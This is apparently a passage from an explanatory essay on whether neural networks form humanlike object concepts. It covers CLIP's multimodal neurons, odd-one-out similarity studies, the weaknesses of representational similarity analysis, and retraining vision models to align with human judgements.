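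It also gives us little evidence about inference. The neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who led the study of the human neurons, said that people "plug visual information into the rich tapestry of memory". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* quotes him without the part about memory, which a note explains was less relevant to the research. But memory is highly relevant to whether a model has a concept, because someone who recognises a spider can then use what they know about spiders.

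Failing to find a "sheep" unit would also not show that a model can't represent sheep. The researchers found no "San Francisco" unit in CLIP, but the model could often identify photographs taken in the city. They believe the information is spread over many units.

### Choosing the odd one out

More recent studies compare how models and people organise collections of objects. In a common test, a person or a model picks the odd one out of three objects. The choice shows which two seem most alike, and researchers combine many such choices into a map of similarities.

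Du and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million of these judgements from language models and models that also accept images for *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The researchers extracted 66 dimensions along which the objects vary, many of which people could interpret. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), the dimensions correlate strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, and models with image input made choices more consistent with people's.

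These results suggest that the models have a humanlike arrangement of concepts, but they don't show that a model can find a sheep in a photograph, because a language model without image input can make the same judgements from the names of the objects. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models trained only on text develop conceptual structures that predict human judgements and align with brain activity. Training on images does seem to help, though. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 word concepts and found that the models matched people well except on sensory and motor aspects. GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did, which the paper associates with GPT-4's additional training on images.

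Correlation with the brain is weaker evidence than it sounds. A common method, representational similarity analysis, shows the same pictures to two systems, such as a brain and a network. For each pair of pictures i and j, it measures how far apart their patterns of activity are in each system, and then correlates the two sets of distances:

similarity = corr(dᵢⱼ in system A, dᵢⱼ in system B)

In an invented example, a brain's patterns for a sheep and a goat are 1 unit apart, those for a sheep and a car are 5 apart, and those for a goat and a car are 6 apart. A network responds only to the position of a coloured dot added to each picture. The dots lie on a line, at 0 for the sheep, −2 for the goat and 10 for the car, so the corresponding distances are 2, 10 and 12. The correlation between the two sets of distances is a perfect 1, although the network represents nothing about animals or cars.

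Bowers and colleagues describe a study by Marin Dujmović and others, who trained a network on photographs with small patches of pixels that revealed the category. The network's similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains rose or fell depending on where they put the patches. With some placements, it matched the score of a network trained on ordinary photographs. A high correlation therefore can't rule out that the models in the 2025 studies rely on similar cues, though this experiment doesn't show that they do.

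### Changing how a model organises objects

Muttenthaler and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) found that networks can be good at telling classes apart but poor at relating broader categories. In the image classifier ViT-B, representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. The researchers gave people three types of odd-one-out task and measured how often vision models made the same choice as most people. Guessing would match about 33% of the time.

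| The three pictures | Original models | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| From the same category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| On either side of a class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

ViT-B had the lowest score on broadly different categories, barely above guessing, although classifiers of its type did nearly as well as people at class boundaries. It could sort objects without representing that a lizard has more in common with a fish than with a plant. That knowledge matters for inference, because someone who learns a new fact about lizards should be more willing to apply it to fish than to fruit.

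The result seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that humanlike concepts emerge naturally. But some of the original models came close to the level of agreement among people, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about matched or slightly beat the better ones. Du and colleagues also don't claim the models' concepts are identical to people's. The two studies tested different models, and the worst results in the table come from an image classifier, which only had to learn which label belongs to each picture.

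Muttenthaler and colleagues then changed how the models organise objects. They adjusted one large vision model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, used it to produce many more choices about ImageNet photographs, and trained other models to reproduce those choices. The retrained models grouped lizards with other animals. They improved in 32 of 40 tests of learning a class from a single example. Their accuracy on ImageNet-A, the photographs chosen because a classifier had failed on them, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

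This experiment offers better evidence than a correlation because the researchers altered the representations and then measured the effect. It suggests that organising objects more as people do can make a model better at recognising difficult ones. Some of the gain may come from the large model that supplied the extra training, since it could pass on visual knowledge as well as human judgements. One way to check would be to retrain the same models on the choices the large model made before it was adjusted to imitate people.
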